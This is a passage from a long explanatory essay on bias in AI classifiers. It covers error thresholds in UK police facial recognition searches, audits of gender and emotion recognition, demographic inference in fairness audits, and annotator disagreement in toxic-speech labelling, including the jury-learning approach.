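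The figures in the police documents can't be derived from this table. A fall from 56% to 14% means that three-quarters of the searches that used to return somebody no longer did. If most of those had returned only strangers, the forces lost little and had fewer false matches to check, but they lost a great deal if poor CCTV images had pushed true matches below the new threshold. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* is some evidence for the first explanation. It found evidence of only 81 positive matches from 4,006 searches by Police Scotland, or 2%. That figure combines the Police National Database with a separate database of child abuse images, so it may not hold elsewhere. But if the yield in England was similar, the great majority of possible matches were wrong even at the higher threshold.

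Forces could have answered the question by recording, for a few hundred searches, which of the candidates lost at the higher threshold were the right person. That would have been a much better basis for the decision than a count of leads, in which a wrong match counts as much as a right one.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use, but the Home Office says the software found over 99% of true matches in the test at the operational setting. Overall recall was 99.0% at a threshold of 0.8 and rose above that only at lower thresholds, so the operational threshold is probably no higher than 0.8. The Home Office also wrote that the bias occurs "in a limited set of circumstances", but those circumstances are probably the normal setting.

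The bias had also been kept from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner said the regulator had learned of the bias only the previous week, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested it on the same volunteers, though its scores use a different scale. The highest score for any stranger was 3,051 and the lowest for any true match was 3,981. At any threshold between those scores, the software made no mistakes of either kind for any group.

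This large improvement weakens the idea that society must choose between catching offenders and treating groups equally. The choice arises because the scores of strangers and true matches overlap, and better software can reduce that overlap. Sony's tests similarly found a skin-tone gap in one face detector but not in another.

However, the software may not repeat this perfect result in practice. A hundred times as many strangers will produce some higher scores, and bad photographs will lower the scores of true matches, so the two ranges will probably overlap. The test was also small. If a fault in the software affected one Black woman in 50, there would be about a 30% chance that it affected none of the 60 Black women in the study.

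Outside the safe range, the old pattern returns in a milder form. When the threshold was low enough that 2% of searches without a true match returned a stranger, the rate was 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for white women. When the overall rate was 5%, the figures were 9.1% and 3.2%. The researchers did not find the differences by sex and ethnicity statistically significant, so even a nearly threefold gap would pass their second test. When the threshold was too high, the software missed more true matches for Black women than for any other group. The Home Office accurately says the algorithm "can be used" at settings without significant variation, but someone still has to choose such a setting and keep to it when forces ask for more leads.

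Comparisons between broad groups can miss larger gaps between narrower ones. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face recognition software, repeats a figure from the Federation of American Scientists: with the best-performing system in March 2025, false positives were 358 times as common among West African women over 65 as among Eastern European men between 35 and 50. The figure appears to come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs continuing tests of commercial face recognition software.

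That compares two groups at opposite extremes, and a ratio alone isn't enough to work out how common the mistakes are. But even rare errors matter in a large database. If the rate for the men were one in ten million comparisons, a search against 100,000 similar men would return a stranger about once in a hundred searches, while a search against 100,000 similar women would return three to four strangers on average. To know whether it had this problem, a police force would need the actual rates for the groups in its own database, at its own threshold.

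### The inspectors' report of November 2026

When the Home Office published the laboratory's results, it asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services to examine how police forces use these searches. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the Guardian's account of the inspectorate's findings.

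Some investigators did not know that a search result was only intelligence and that they needed to make further enquiries before acting on it. Others knew this but did not always check enough. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a result and took inappropriate action. Some users submitted probe images that were blurred or showed several faces. Forces had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, so the people in them could still be falsely matched.

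These findings weaken the best argument for the lower threshold, that human checks make false candidates harmless. They do not show how often the checks fail, and "a small number of cases" may be a very small share of so many searches. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, so forces were presumably still using Cognitec's software when the inspectors visited.

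According to CaraComp, the inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them returned at least one possible match. If the inspectors counted the same way as the police chiefs, that is well above the 56% forces got before the threshold went up in 2024. CaraComp also reports that the police did not always log their searches, which makes the absence of reported wrongful arrests even less informative.

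Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that the inspectorate had itself urged forces in 2025 to "fully exploit" the technology and to search the databases before closing any investigation. The two positions are compatible if the checks work, but every additional search gives officers more checks to make.

The inspectors called for clearer legislation because no comprehensive law governs the searches. A week earlier, the government had promised an independent watchdog and new safeguards in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). A useful rule would make forces publish their threshold and record whether each candidate they pursued was the right person. Parliament could then debate the value of these leads knowing how many are false.

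## Reading gender and emotion from faces

A police face search has a right answer even when it returns the wrong person, and a clear photograph usually contains enough information to find it. Companies also sell software that reports whether a face is male or female, or whether the person is angry. The person in the photograph can often answer such questions at once, but people dispute whether anyone can read the answer from the picture.

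### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested gender classifiers on a new set of photographs because the existing sets contained few dark-skinned women. Dark-skinned women made up 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a set released by the US government. The new set consisted of official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments have an unusually high share of women, and their members' skin ranges from very dark to very light.

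A dermatologist assigned each person one of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Buolamwini and Gebru counted the three lightest types as lighter skin and the other three as darker. They labelled people male or female from their names, their titles and the photographs. In April and May 2017 they tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++.

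| Share misclassified | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everybody | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women, August 2018 | 1.5% | 4.1% | 17.0% |

(The paper defines its error rate as the share of "female" or "male" results that were wrong. Its totals add up only if the figures are shares of the people in each group, so the table treats them that way.)

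A company could have advertised around 90% accuracy without mentioning that darker-skinned women, who were a fifth of the people, accounted for well over half of the errors.

One possible explanation was that the European parliaments had better photographs. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and skin types varied. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. The perfect score for lighter-skinned women means little because the set included only about two dozen of them, but the program also classified all of the roughly 190 darker-skinned men correctly. Skin colour could still be a cause, since a program that found dark faces harder to classify and answered "male" when in doubt would produce the same pattern. *Review of Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition* (Kotwal and Marcel, 2025)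 cites later work that treated lips, eyes and cheeks as more important than skin tone. Makeup alters all three, so the programs may partly have been detecting makeup.

All three companies had released new versions by August 2018, when researchers repeated the test. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the original study did not cover, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. Being named in public therefore seems to have helped, although nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored a year earlier. IBM's own version of the test gave an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women instead of 17%, because IBM counted only results with at least 99% confidence.

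Kotwal and Marcel point out that *Gender Shades* tested gender classification, not face recognition. People often cite it in debates about police searches, but a better score on either task doesn't guarantee a better score on the other.

### Two labels for everyone

Buolamwini and Gebru called labelling faces only as male or female reductionist. They also noted that none of the companies explained whether "male" referred to biological sex or to gender identity, which left it unclear what the label measured.

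The difference matters for trans people, whose gender is not the one that others expected from their sex at birth. Some are men or women, while others are non-binary, so neither word fits them. In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) examined 58 research papers on gender recognition from 1995 to 2017. About 95% treated gender as having exactly two categories, and 72% treated it as something that can't change. Many did so only implicitly, for example by using a dataset with two labels without mentioning that anything might be missing. In one paper, the researchers wrote that they suspected a photograph tagged as female showed "a man in a wig", without considering that the tag might be right.

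For *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) collected 2,450 clear photographs from Instagram, 350 for each of seven hashtags, and ran them through programs from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft. They took the hashtag as the ground truth.

| Hashtag | Average recall |
|---|---|
| #woman | 98.3% |
| #man | 97.6% |
| #transwoman | 87.3% |
| #transman | 70.5% |
| #nonbinary, #genderqueer, #agender | 0% |

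Scheuerman and colleagues knew the result would be zero before they tested the programs, because the programs could return only male or female (or, in Clarifai's case, masculine or feminine). One person had written in capitals that nobody should call them a girl, and every program that classified gender labelled them "female".

CU Boulder's press release, *Facial recognition software has a gender problem* (2019), states that facial recognition systems misclassify transgender people more than a third of the time. Among trans men and women, that fits only Amazon's 38% error rate for trans men. The average error rates were about 30% for trans men and 13% for trans women. Scheuerman and colleagues suggest that the companies trained their programs on too narrow a range of men. Alternatively, many of the people posting under #transman may have been early in their transition, in which case the figure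 would be too high for trans men in general.

The programs' output can also hide uncertainty. Clarifai gave one picture of a young woman a score of 0.500002 for female and 0.49997 for male. A service that returns only a label would report this near-tie the same way as a clear case. Clarifai at least calls its category "gender appearance", which is a more modest claim about how somebody looks.

How much a mistake matters depends on the use. Keyes found proposals for cameras that would alert an operator when someone of the "wrong" gender entered a bathroom. Suppose women make 1,000 visits to a women's bathroom, ten of them by trans women. At the error rates in the table, the camera would raise about 17 false alarms for women who are not trans and one for a trans woman, though a trans woman would be about seven times as likely to set off an alarm on each visit. Keyes fears that an alarm could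 bring the police.

### Why equal error rates are not enough

Better software could probably close much of the gap for trans men and trans women, and Keyes accepts that researchers have built systems that include trans people in their data. But a program with two labels has a recall of zero for non-binary people at every threshold, so it can have equal recall for women, men and non-binary people only if it misclassifies everyone.

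An audit could easily miss this if the annotators also have only two gender labels. A program that reproduces their labels will get perfect scores for every group and still misclassify every non-binary person.

The obvious repair is a third label, but that helps only if the photograph shows who should get it. Suppose that 100 people look alike in every respect a camera can record, and that 90 of them are women and ten are non-binary. A program that sees only the pictures cannot separate them. If it answers "non-binary" for a share q of the pictures, chosen at random, then

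recall for non-binary people = q

recall for women = 1 − q

The recalls for the two groups always add up to 100%. A developer who wants the highest accuracy will set q to zero, which gives 90% accuracy and misclassifies all ten non-binary people. Equal recall requires q to be one half. The program then classifies half of each group correctly, so its accuracy falls to 50%, and it is no better at telling who is non-binary.

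Real photographs contain some clues, such as hairstyles and clothes, so a program could do better than this. But it would rely on stereotypes about how non-binary people dress, and it would misclassify those who don't fit them.

Keyes's deeper objection applies even to a program that makes no errors. To be trans, on this view, is to know one's gender better than the people who assigned it, so a trans-inclusive system for assigning gender without consent is "a contradiction in terms". This is persuasive for a camera on a bathroom door, where the software's answer overrides the person's own. It is less persuasive as a claim that gender can't be inferred at all, since the programs' labels matched how 98% of the people under #woman and #man described themselves, though an accurate guess can still have no authority over the person it is about. Keyes advises asking people their gender, or looking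 for whatever gender was a proxy for. For example, a shop that wants to know who might buy a dress can use what customers have looked at before.

### Scowls and anger

It is also easier to find out what people feel by asking them than by photographing them. But there is often a fact about whether someone is angry, and the doubt is about how reliably their face shows it.

Many people, including some scientists, believe that anger, sadness, happiness, disgust, fear and surprise each have their own facial expression. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four co-authors examined this belief in a 2019 review, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They went through more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*, and concluded that typical studies do not capture how differently people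 express emotions in real life. The Times' *Scientists frown at technology’s ability to read facial expressions* (2019) quotes Barrett as saying that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry, and move their faces in other meaningful ways the rest of the time.

An expression is useful evidence of an emotion only if people usually make it when they have the emotion and seldom make it otherwise. Suppose a camera watches an employee at 2,000 moments, and she is angry at 100 of them. She scowls at 25 of those. She also scowls at 5% (an invented figure) of the other 1,900 moments, perhaps because she is concentrating or the sun is in her eyes, which adds 95 scowls. Software that detected scowls perfectly and reported each one as anger would be right 25 times out of 120, or 21%, and would miss 75 of the 100 moments when she was angry. A better camera wouldn't reduce these errors, because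 the software already detects every scowl.

Later work supports this. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* cites a meta-analysis of 76 studies (4,487 participants) designed to test the theory that each basic emotion has its own expression. People made the expected face in about 22% of cases. The correlation between the expected face and the emotion was 0.31, so each accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other.

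The study of actors, which Barrett co-wrote, addresses a weakness in earlier research. According to Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements–and neither can AI*, researchers used to give ordinary people or amateur actors a bare prompt, such as that a cousin had just died, and ask what face they would make. Such prompts invite stereotyped expressions. The newer study used photographs of professional actors and found that their expressions varied. Acting an emotion isn't the same as feeling it, so this is weaker evidence about real anger than the meta-analysis. But it suggests that even people trained to show emotions rarely use one standard face for each.

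Defenders of the basic-emotion theory argue that the natural expression doesn't always appear because people hide their feelings, follow local customs about what to show, and differ in their facial muscles. They may be right, and psychologists still disagree. But the dispute makes little difference to an employer who uses software to read emotions from faces. If a waiter smiles at a rude customer because his job requires it, the software will misread him whichever theory is true.

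This evidence concerns faces shown without context. In *Context Reconsidered*, Barrett returns to her favourite example, a close-up of Serena Williams just after she beat her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. Viewers read the face differently once they know she has won. Software that was also given the score might do better, but much of its answer would then come from the score.

### Microsoft's withdrawal and the EU's ban

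In June 2022 Microsoft announced it would withdraw the parts of its face software that inferred emotion, gender, age and several other attributes. New customers lost access at once, and existing customers kept it for a year. Microsoft said experts did not agree on what "emotions" are, and that inferences from faces might not carry over from one use, region or group to another. It also cited privacy and the risk of stereotyping. It kept the features in Seeing AI, an app that describes the world to blind people.

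Microsoft dropped its gender classifier after nearly closing the accuracy gap that had made the software notorious. In the repeat of the *Gender Shades* test, the classifier's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5%.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers software that uses biometric data, such as faces, voices or the way people type, but not software that reads only the text of an email. Pain and tiredness don't count as emotions, so an employer may use a camera that warns a driver who is falling asleep. The ban also doesn't cover software that detects a smile without inferring a feeling from it. A hotel that scored its receptionists on how often they smiled might therefore fall outside the ban, although the effect on staff would probably be similar.

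Outside work and education, emotion recognition remains legal. A shop, for example, may use it on customers but must tell them. The Act's high-risk rules will also apply from their postponed start date.

The Act's preamble gives two reasons for the ban, which are that the science is weak and that employees and students are in a poor position to refuse. The second reason explains the exceptions better than the first, because a medical purpose does not make a face easier to read. A hospital would still need evidence that the software works on its patients.

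The ban seems justified on present evidence. Technology Networks' *Facial expression analysis tells us little about emotion* reports that some companies were experimenting with software that tracks job applicants' faces in interviews. Barrett and her co-authors said that such software might detect facial movements but not their psychological meaning. An applicant who loses a job this way cannot easily show that she was not nervous or hostile.

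### Audits need categories

The best defence of demographic labels is that nobody can find a gap between groups without knowing who belongs to each group. If Buolamwini and Gebru had not sorted people by sex and skin type, they would have seen only that the three programs had accuracies of 88% to 94%, and would have missed the gaps between groups.

This is a good argument for having labels, but not for letting software guess the labels of people who can be asked. Labels are also easier to justify in an audit than in deciding who may use a bathroom, because an auditor uses them to calculate averages and takes no action against the individuals. The AI Act similarly bans software that deduces a person's race from biometric data, but exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired datasets.

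Auditors have to choose which categories to compare, and researchers choose differently. Kotwal and Marcel report that studies use "race" and "ethnicity" interchangeably, and that "Asian" often means only East Asian. Skin tone avoids some of these problems, but the Fitzpatrick scale uses three of its six types for people who look white. One alternative, the Monk scale, has ten tones. In a 2019 test in Maryland, the amount of light a person's skin reflects predicted recognition performance better than race did. The best category depends on what the auditor suspects is causing the errors. If she suspects the camera, which responds to reflected light, she can measure how much light the skin reflects. Ancestry may be more useful if she suspects that the developers collected too few photographs in some countries.

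### When software guesses the groups

Large datasets seldom come with demographic labels, and adding them by hand is slow, so researchers often use a classifier. Fournier-Montgieux, Le Borgne and colleagues analyse how the classifier's mistakes affect a fairness audit in *Reliable and Reproducible Demographic Inference for Fairness in Face Analysis* (2025). On a standard test, the most widely used classifier, FairFace, assigns 88% of faces to the correct one of four ethnic groups.

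Take two groups, A and B, which make up shares π(A) and π(B) of the people. The system under audit succeeds for a share p(A) of the first group and p(B) of the second. Let c(A→B) be the share of group A whom the classifier labels B, and c(B→B) the share of group B whom it labels correctly. The success rate that the auditor measures for B then differs from the true one by

π(A) · c(A→B) · (p(A) − p(B)) ÷ (π(A) · c(A→B) + π(B) · c(B→B))

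The denominator is the number of people labelled B, and the numerator is the number of them who belong to A, multiplied by the true gap. If the system works better for A, the members of A who are labelled B raise B's score. The table shows the effect when the classifier labels 88% of each group correctly.

| | True success rate | Measured, groups of 500 and 500 | Measured, groups of 900 and 100 |
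|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 95% | 93.2% | 94.8% |
| Group B | 80% | 81.8% | 88.3% |
| Gap | 15 points | 11.4 points | 6.5 points |

The audit misses about a quarter of the gap when the groups are the same size, and more than half when B is a small minority. With 900 people in A and 100 in B, the classifier labels 196 people as B: 108 from A, which is 12% of that group, and 88 from B, which is 88%. This is a serious weakness because the groups that audits are supposed to protect are often small.

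If the auditor knows how often the classifier makes each mistake, she can undo the distortion by solving two equations. In the last column, this recovers 95% and 80% exactly. With a limited sample, though, the correction magnifies random error. With two groups, it can multiply the variance by up to 1.7 if the classifier is right 88% of the time, and by up to 25 if it is right 60% of the time. To measure the classifier's error rates, she also needs a set of people whose true groups she knows.

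All this assumes that, within a group, the classifier's mistakes are independent of the system's failures. With two groups, independent mistakes can shrink a gap but never create one. As with WIDER-FAIR's ethnicity labels, though, a dim photograph may cause errors by both the labeller and the system under audit. Suppose that groups A and B each have 400 bright pictures and 100 dim ones, and that the system fails on half the dim pictures and none of the bright ones, so its true success rate is 90% for both groups. If the classifier labels every dim picture B and gets the bright ones right, the measured success rates are 100% for A and 83% for B, a gap of 17 points where none exists.

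Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues also warn against judging the classifier by its fairness score alone. A classifier that guesses at random is about equally accurate for every group, so it gets a nearly perfect score. They add a check that different photographs of one person receive the same label. This is sensible, but a classifier that gives a person the same wrong label every time would pass. Asking people how they identify, as Sony did for FHIBE, avoids most of these problems, but it costs more.

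### What comparing groups leaves out

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a standard textbook on fairness in machine learning, thinks the field has put too much effort into comparisons of this kind. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that even if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, it would still be doubtful whether a state should jail people for crimes they have not yet committed. Defendants might also still be unable to understand or challenge their scores. He accepts that other scholars study these questions, but argues that discrimination between groups has come to dominate the debate, partly because it is a neat problem for computer scientists and manageable for companies.

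Narayanan's main example is hiring software, some of which assesses applicants from video interviews. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has allowed an independent audit of whether its scores predict job performance. When journalists tested one such product, Retorio, digitally adding a bookshelf to the background or glasses to an applicant's face raised the applicant's scores considerably. A program that scored applicants at random would also pass a bias audit. Narayanan thinks it would still wrong them by making them perform for a machine that could not assess them. Employers mostly use these tools for low-paid work in shops and call centres, and an audit of a single tool will not detect this kind of inequality.

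He is right about hiring software, and the same reasoning applies to emotion recognition. Microsoft's withdrawal and the EU's ban were mostly based on concerns he wants to see raised more often, about whether the inference works and whether people can refuse it.

But comparing groups can also reveal that a product doesn't work. Before *Gender Shades*, the three companies' documentation gave no accuracy figures for their gender classifiers on the usual tests. The paper's comparison showed that two of the classifiers misclassified about a third of darker-skinned women. Narayanan himself credits the fairness movement with forcing companies to correct some discriminatory systems. An auditor of software that scores job applicants should first check whether the scores predict anything about job performance. If they don't, there is no reason to compare groups.

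## Toxic speech and annotators who disagree

Online platforms use software to find toxic comments, a term that usually covers insults, threats, hate speech and other things people don't want to read. A person in a photograph can often settle a dispute about their own gender, but neither the writer nor the target of a comment can settle whether it is toxic. Developers therefore ask annotators, who often disagree.

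### How votes become a label

A developer pays several people to rate each comment, takes the majority's answer as the ground truth and trains a classifier to predict it. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, object that this resolves disagreements without anybody choosing how to resolve them. The developer discards the outvoted answers before training, so the training data doesn't show that anyone disagreed.

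Suppose 20% of people in group A and 80% of people in group B would call a comment toxic, perhaps because it jokes about group B.

| Annotators | Share who call it toxic | Majority label |
|---|---|---|
| Four in five from group A | 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 80% = 32% | not toxic |
| Four in five from group B | 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 80% = 68% | toxic |

The comment and people's opinions of it are the same in both rows, so the label depends entirely on whom the developer hired. A classifier that learned the first label would match the ground truth, but four in five members of group B would consider it wrong.

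Gordon and colleagues cite a toxicity classifier that scored 0.95 on a common measure, the chance of ranking a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5. When the test properly accounted for the outvoted annotators, the classifier's score fell to 0.73. Training on the individual votes instead of the majority label doesn't solve this, because a classifier that can give only one answer per comment makes the fewest mistakes by giving the largest group's answer.

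### What more annotators can fix

Some disagreement comes from carelessness. Annotators get tired, overlook the word "not" or click the wrong button. Suppose a comment is plainly harmless, but each annotator independently has a 20% chance of labelling it toxic by mistake. The table shows how often a majority would call this comment toxic, compared with the disputed comment above.

| | 5 annotators | 15 annotators |
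|---|---|---|
| Harmless comment, careless annotators | 6% | 0.4% |
| Disputed comment, most annotators from group A | 19% | 7% |
| Disputed comment, most annotators from group B | 81% | 93% |

Adding annotators cancels out careless mistakes, so the label is nearly always correct when carelessness is the only source of disagreement. It also makes the label of a disputed comment more predictable, but that label reflects the view of the larger group. In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, the label becomes more reliable but not more valid.

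A developer who sees a four-to-one vote can't tell whether the fifth annotator made a mistake or really disagreed. One simple test is to show annotators some of the same comments again a few weeks later, since people usually repeat an opinion but seldom repeat a mistake. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset in which annotators answer several linked questions about each comment, the annotators reviewed their disagreements and sorted them by cause. Some were plain errors. In others, both answers were correct, or the disagreement followed from an earlier one, as when two people who disagree about whether a comment is toxic also disagree about whom it harms. The rest could not be explained in any of these ways. The sorting was often difficult because the answers depended on one another, and the annotators were judging their own work, but it does help separate mistakes from differences of opinion.

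### Tweets in African American English

Careful annotators can also lack the knowledge to judge a comment. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, using African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans use and that often appears on social media. Some of its ordinary expressions look rude to outsiders. Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's Jigsaw unit, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, though speakers of the dialect consider both sentences harmless.

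Sap and colleagues examined two collections of tweets widely used to train classifiers. One held about 25,000 tweets, which its makers found by starting from a list of 1,000 terms associated with hate speech. At least three paid annotators labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive or neither, and the majority's answer became the label. The other held about 100,000 tweets with five annotators each, and its labels included "abusive" and "hateful". A separate program estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. In both collections, tweets that looked more like African American English were more likely to have a toxic label.

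The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection and measured its mistakes against the annotators' labels.

| | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier: inoffensive tweets wrongly marked offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| First classifier: overall accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Second classifier: other tweets wrongly marked abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Second classifier: abusive, hateful or spam tweets wrongly passed | 4.2% | 30.5% |

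A developer who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the first classifier worked better on African American English. It scored 94% despite wrongly flagging 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets, because the annotators had labelled so few tweets in that dialect inoffensive. The true error rate is probably higher than 46.3%, since that figure was calculated from faulty labels.

On a further 56 million tweets, the classifiers marked those in African American English as offensive or abusive more than twice as often as those in white-aligned English. On tweets by people who had reported their own race, the rate for Black authors was 1.5 times the rate for white authors. Nobody had labelled these tweets for toxicity, so the comparison shows bias only if tweets in the two dialects are equally toxic on average, an assumption Sap and colleagues state. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019),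 in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same pattern with classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

To find out how much of the problem came from missing information, Sap and colleagues had new annotators rate 1,351 tweets, each five times under each of three conditions. Some annotators saw only the tweet. Others also saw its estimated dialect and were told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. The rest were asked to consider the author's likely race directly. The table shows how often they answered "yes" about tweets in African American English.

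| | Tweet only | Told the dialect | Told the likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could offend anyone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offends me | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Telling annotators about the dialect changed what they thought other people might find offensive. It had no statistically significant effect on their own reactions, though the effect of race was significant. This suggests that ignorance explains much of the labelling and that an extra line of text can correct some of that ignorance.

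The evidence is limited because about 75% of the annotators were white and, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge, some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. A lower share of "yes" answers also doesn't by itself show that the labels improved, since telling annotators to be lenient would lower it too. Comparing the new labels with those of people who speak the dialect would be a better test.

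*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) warns that a classifier could link the dialect with abuse even if every annotation were perfect. That could easily happen with a dataset built from a list of suspect words, because the harmless tweets in which Black users say those words to their friends would be underrepresented among the harmless examples. A classifier that reads only the text also can't learn that a word is friendly from one speaker and insulting from another, even if the annotators know the difference.

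The problem extends beyond race. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2021 study in which a widely used toxicity detector rated the Twitter accounts of many prominent American drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

### Annotators' beliefs

Two people can understand a post equally well and still disagree about whether it is racist. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts were in African American English, five contained swearwords, including one about mosquito bites, and five expressed prejudice against Black people without swearing, such as "Where is white history month?" Participants also answered questions about their politics and beliefs.

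The best predictor of how racist people found the anti-Black posts was their score on a scale of racist beliefs, which covers resentment of racial minorities and denial that racial inequality exists. People who scored higher on the scale saw less racism in the posts (correlation −0.57). Racism ratings also tended to be lower among people more committed to free speech, even for offensive speech (−0.47), and higher among people who believed more strongly that hate speech does harm (+0.53). Conservatives rated the anti-Black posts as less racist than liberals did, but tended to rate the posts in African American English as more toxic.

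Race made less difference. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white participants rated them 3.59. The two groups' ratings of how racist the posts were did not differ significantly. A developer could therefore hire annotators in proportion to the population's racial make-up and still get different labels from one year to the next if the annotators' politics changed.

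The scale and the rating partly measure the same opinion, since someone who believes that Black Americans no longer face inequality will presumably see nothing racist in a post that implies the same. This makes the correlation less surprising, but it supports the view that these disagreements are about values and politics, and that more training or a second look would be unlikely to remove them. The link with racist beliefs also held in a second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post.

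The 2021 study also found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts agreed most closely with the ratings of annotators who scored high on the racist-beliefs scale. This doesn't show that such people labelled its training data, because a detector that relies heavily on rude words would also give a low score to a polite question about white history month, and so agree with those annotators for a different reason. The effect on Black users who complained that it had missed such posts would be the same under either explanation.

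### Writing better instructions

Since a line about dialect changed people's answers, a developer might hope that fuller instructions would remove most of the disagreement. The platform could ask whether a comment breaks a written rule, such as one against threats or against calling a group inferior, instead of whether it is toxic. People with different values can often agree on whether someone has broken a rule, just as a football referee can apply an offside rule he dislikes.

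This works well for threats but much less well for jokes and insinuations. Sap and colleagues note in the 2021 study that earlier researchers who gave annotators a fixed definition of hate speech still found a lot of disagreement. Hiring experts does not easily solve the problem, because *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) reports that experts and crowd workers are prone to similar biases, and argues for better annotator training on that basis.

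The more basic objection is that detailed instructions can produce agreement without resolving the dispute. If a platform's guidelines state that complaints about white history month are acceptable, annotators will label them consistently, but only because whoever wrote the guidelines took a side. Still, users can read a published rule and argue against it, which they can't do with the votes of unknown annotators.

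### Predicting the spread of opinion

Another response is not to reduce the votes to a single label. A classifier can learn to predict the share of annotators who would call a comment toxic, so that it outputs 32% for the joke about group B instead of "not toxic". The prediction then still reflects the outvoted annotators' views, and a platform can treat a comment that divides people differently from one that offends nobody.

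Gordon and colleagues object that such a figure shows how many people disagree but not who they are or why. In each group, 32% might find a second comment toxic, perhaps because it contains a swearword. A pool that is mostly group A would then give that comment and the joke the same score of 32%, although only the joke offends most of the people it is about. The score also depends on who is recruited, since the joke would get 68% from the other pool. And the platform must eventually choose a threshold for taking comments down.

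*A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) predicts how annotators from different groups would judge a comment, taking into account which group the comment targets. These predictions would distinguish the joke from the swearword, but a moderator would still have to decide what to do when the groups' predicted judgments conflict.

The spread of annotators' votes can also help a platform decide which comments to send to a human moderator. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) tests whether a language model can find divisive comments without seeing any human votes on them. It compares several pieces of reasoning that the model produces about the same comment, assuming that these will differ more when people would disagree. The paper describes disagreement among annotators as a guide to which comments need review, not a direct measure of conflicting values.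 A moderator has more time and context than the software, but still has to choose between the conflicting views.

### Choosing a jury

Gordon and colleagues propose that developers make that choice openly. Their system learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment, much as a film site predicts what a subscriber would think of a film. A moderator then specifies the make-up of an imaginary 12-person jury, for example six women and six men, or at least four Black jurors. The program picks annotators who fit the description, predicts their ratings and takes the average. It repeats this with 100 different juries of the same make-up and reports the median result.

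The system can change the jury to suit the comment, for instance by adding women when a post is about sexual harassment. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision. For the joke about group B, increasing the number of jurors from that group from five to seven would reverse the decision, raising the average share of the jury that calls the joke toxic from 45% to 55%.

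In a trial, 16 moderators from Discord and Reddit designed juries for an invented platform. The existing dataset's annotators were 74% white. Compared with those annotators, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. These juries changed 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions on average, mostly on comments that annotators already disagreed about more. Some of those changes may have had nothing to do with who was on the jury, because the jury system is also more accurate than the standard classifier at predicting the same annotators' ratings. A fairer comparison would have run the jury system with the dataset's original mix of people.

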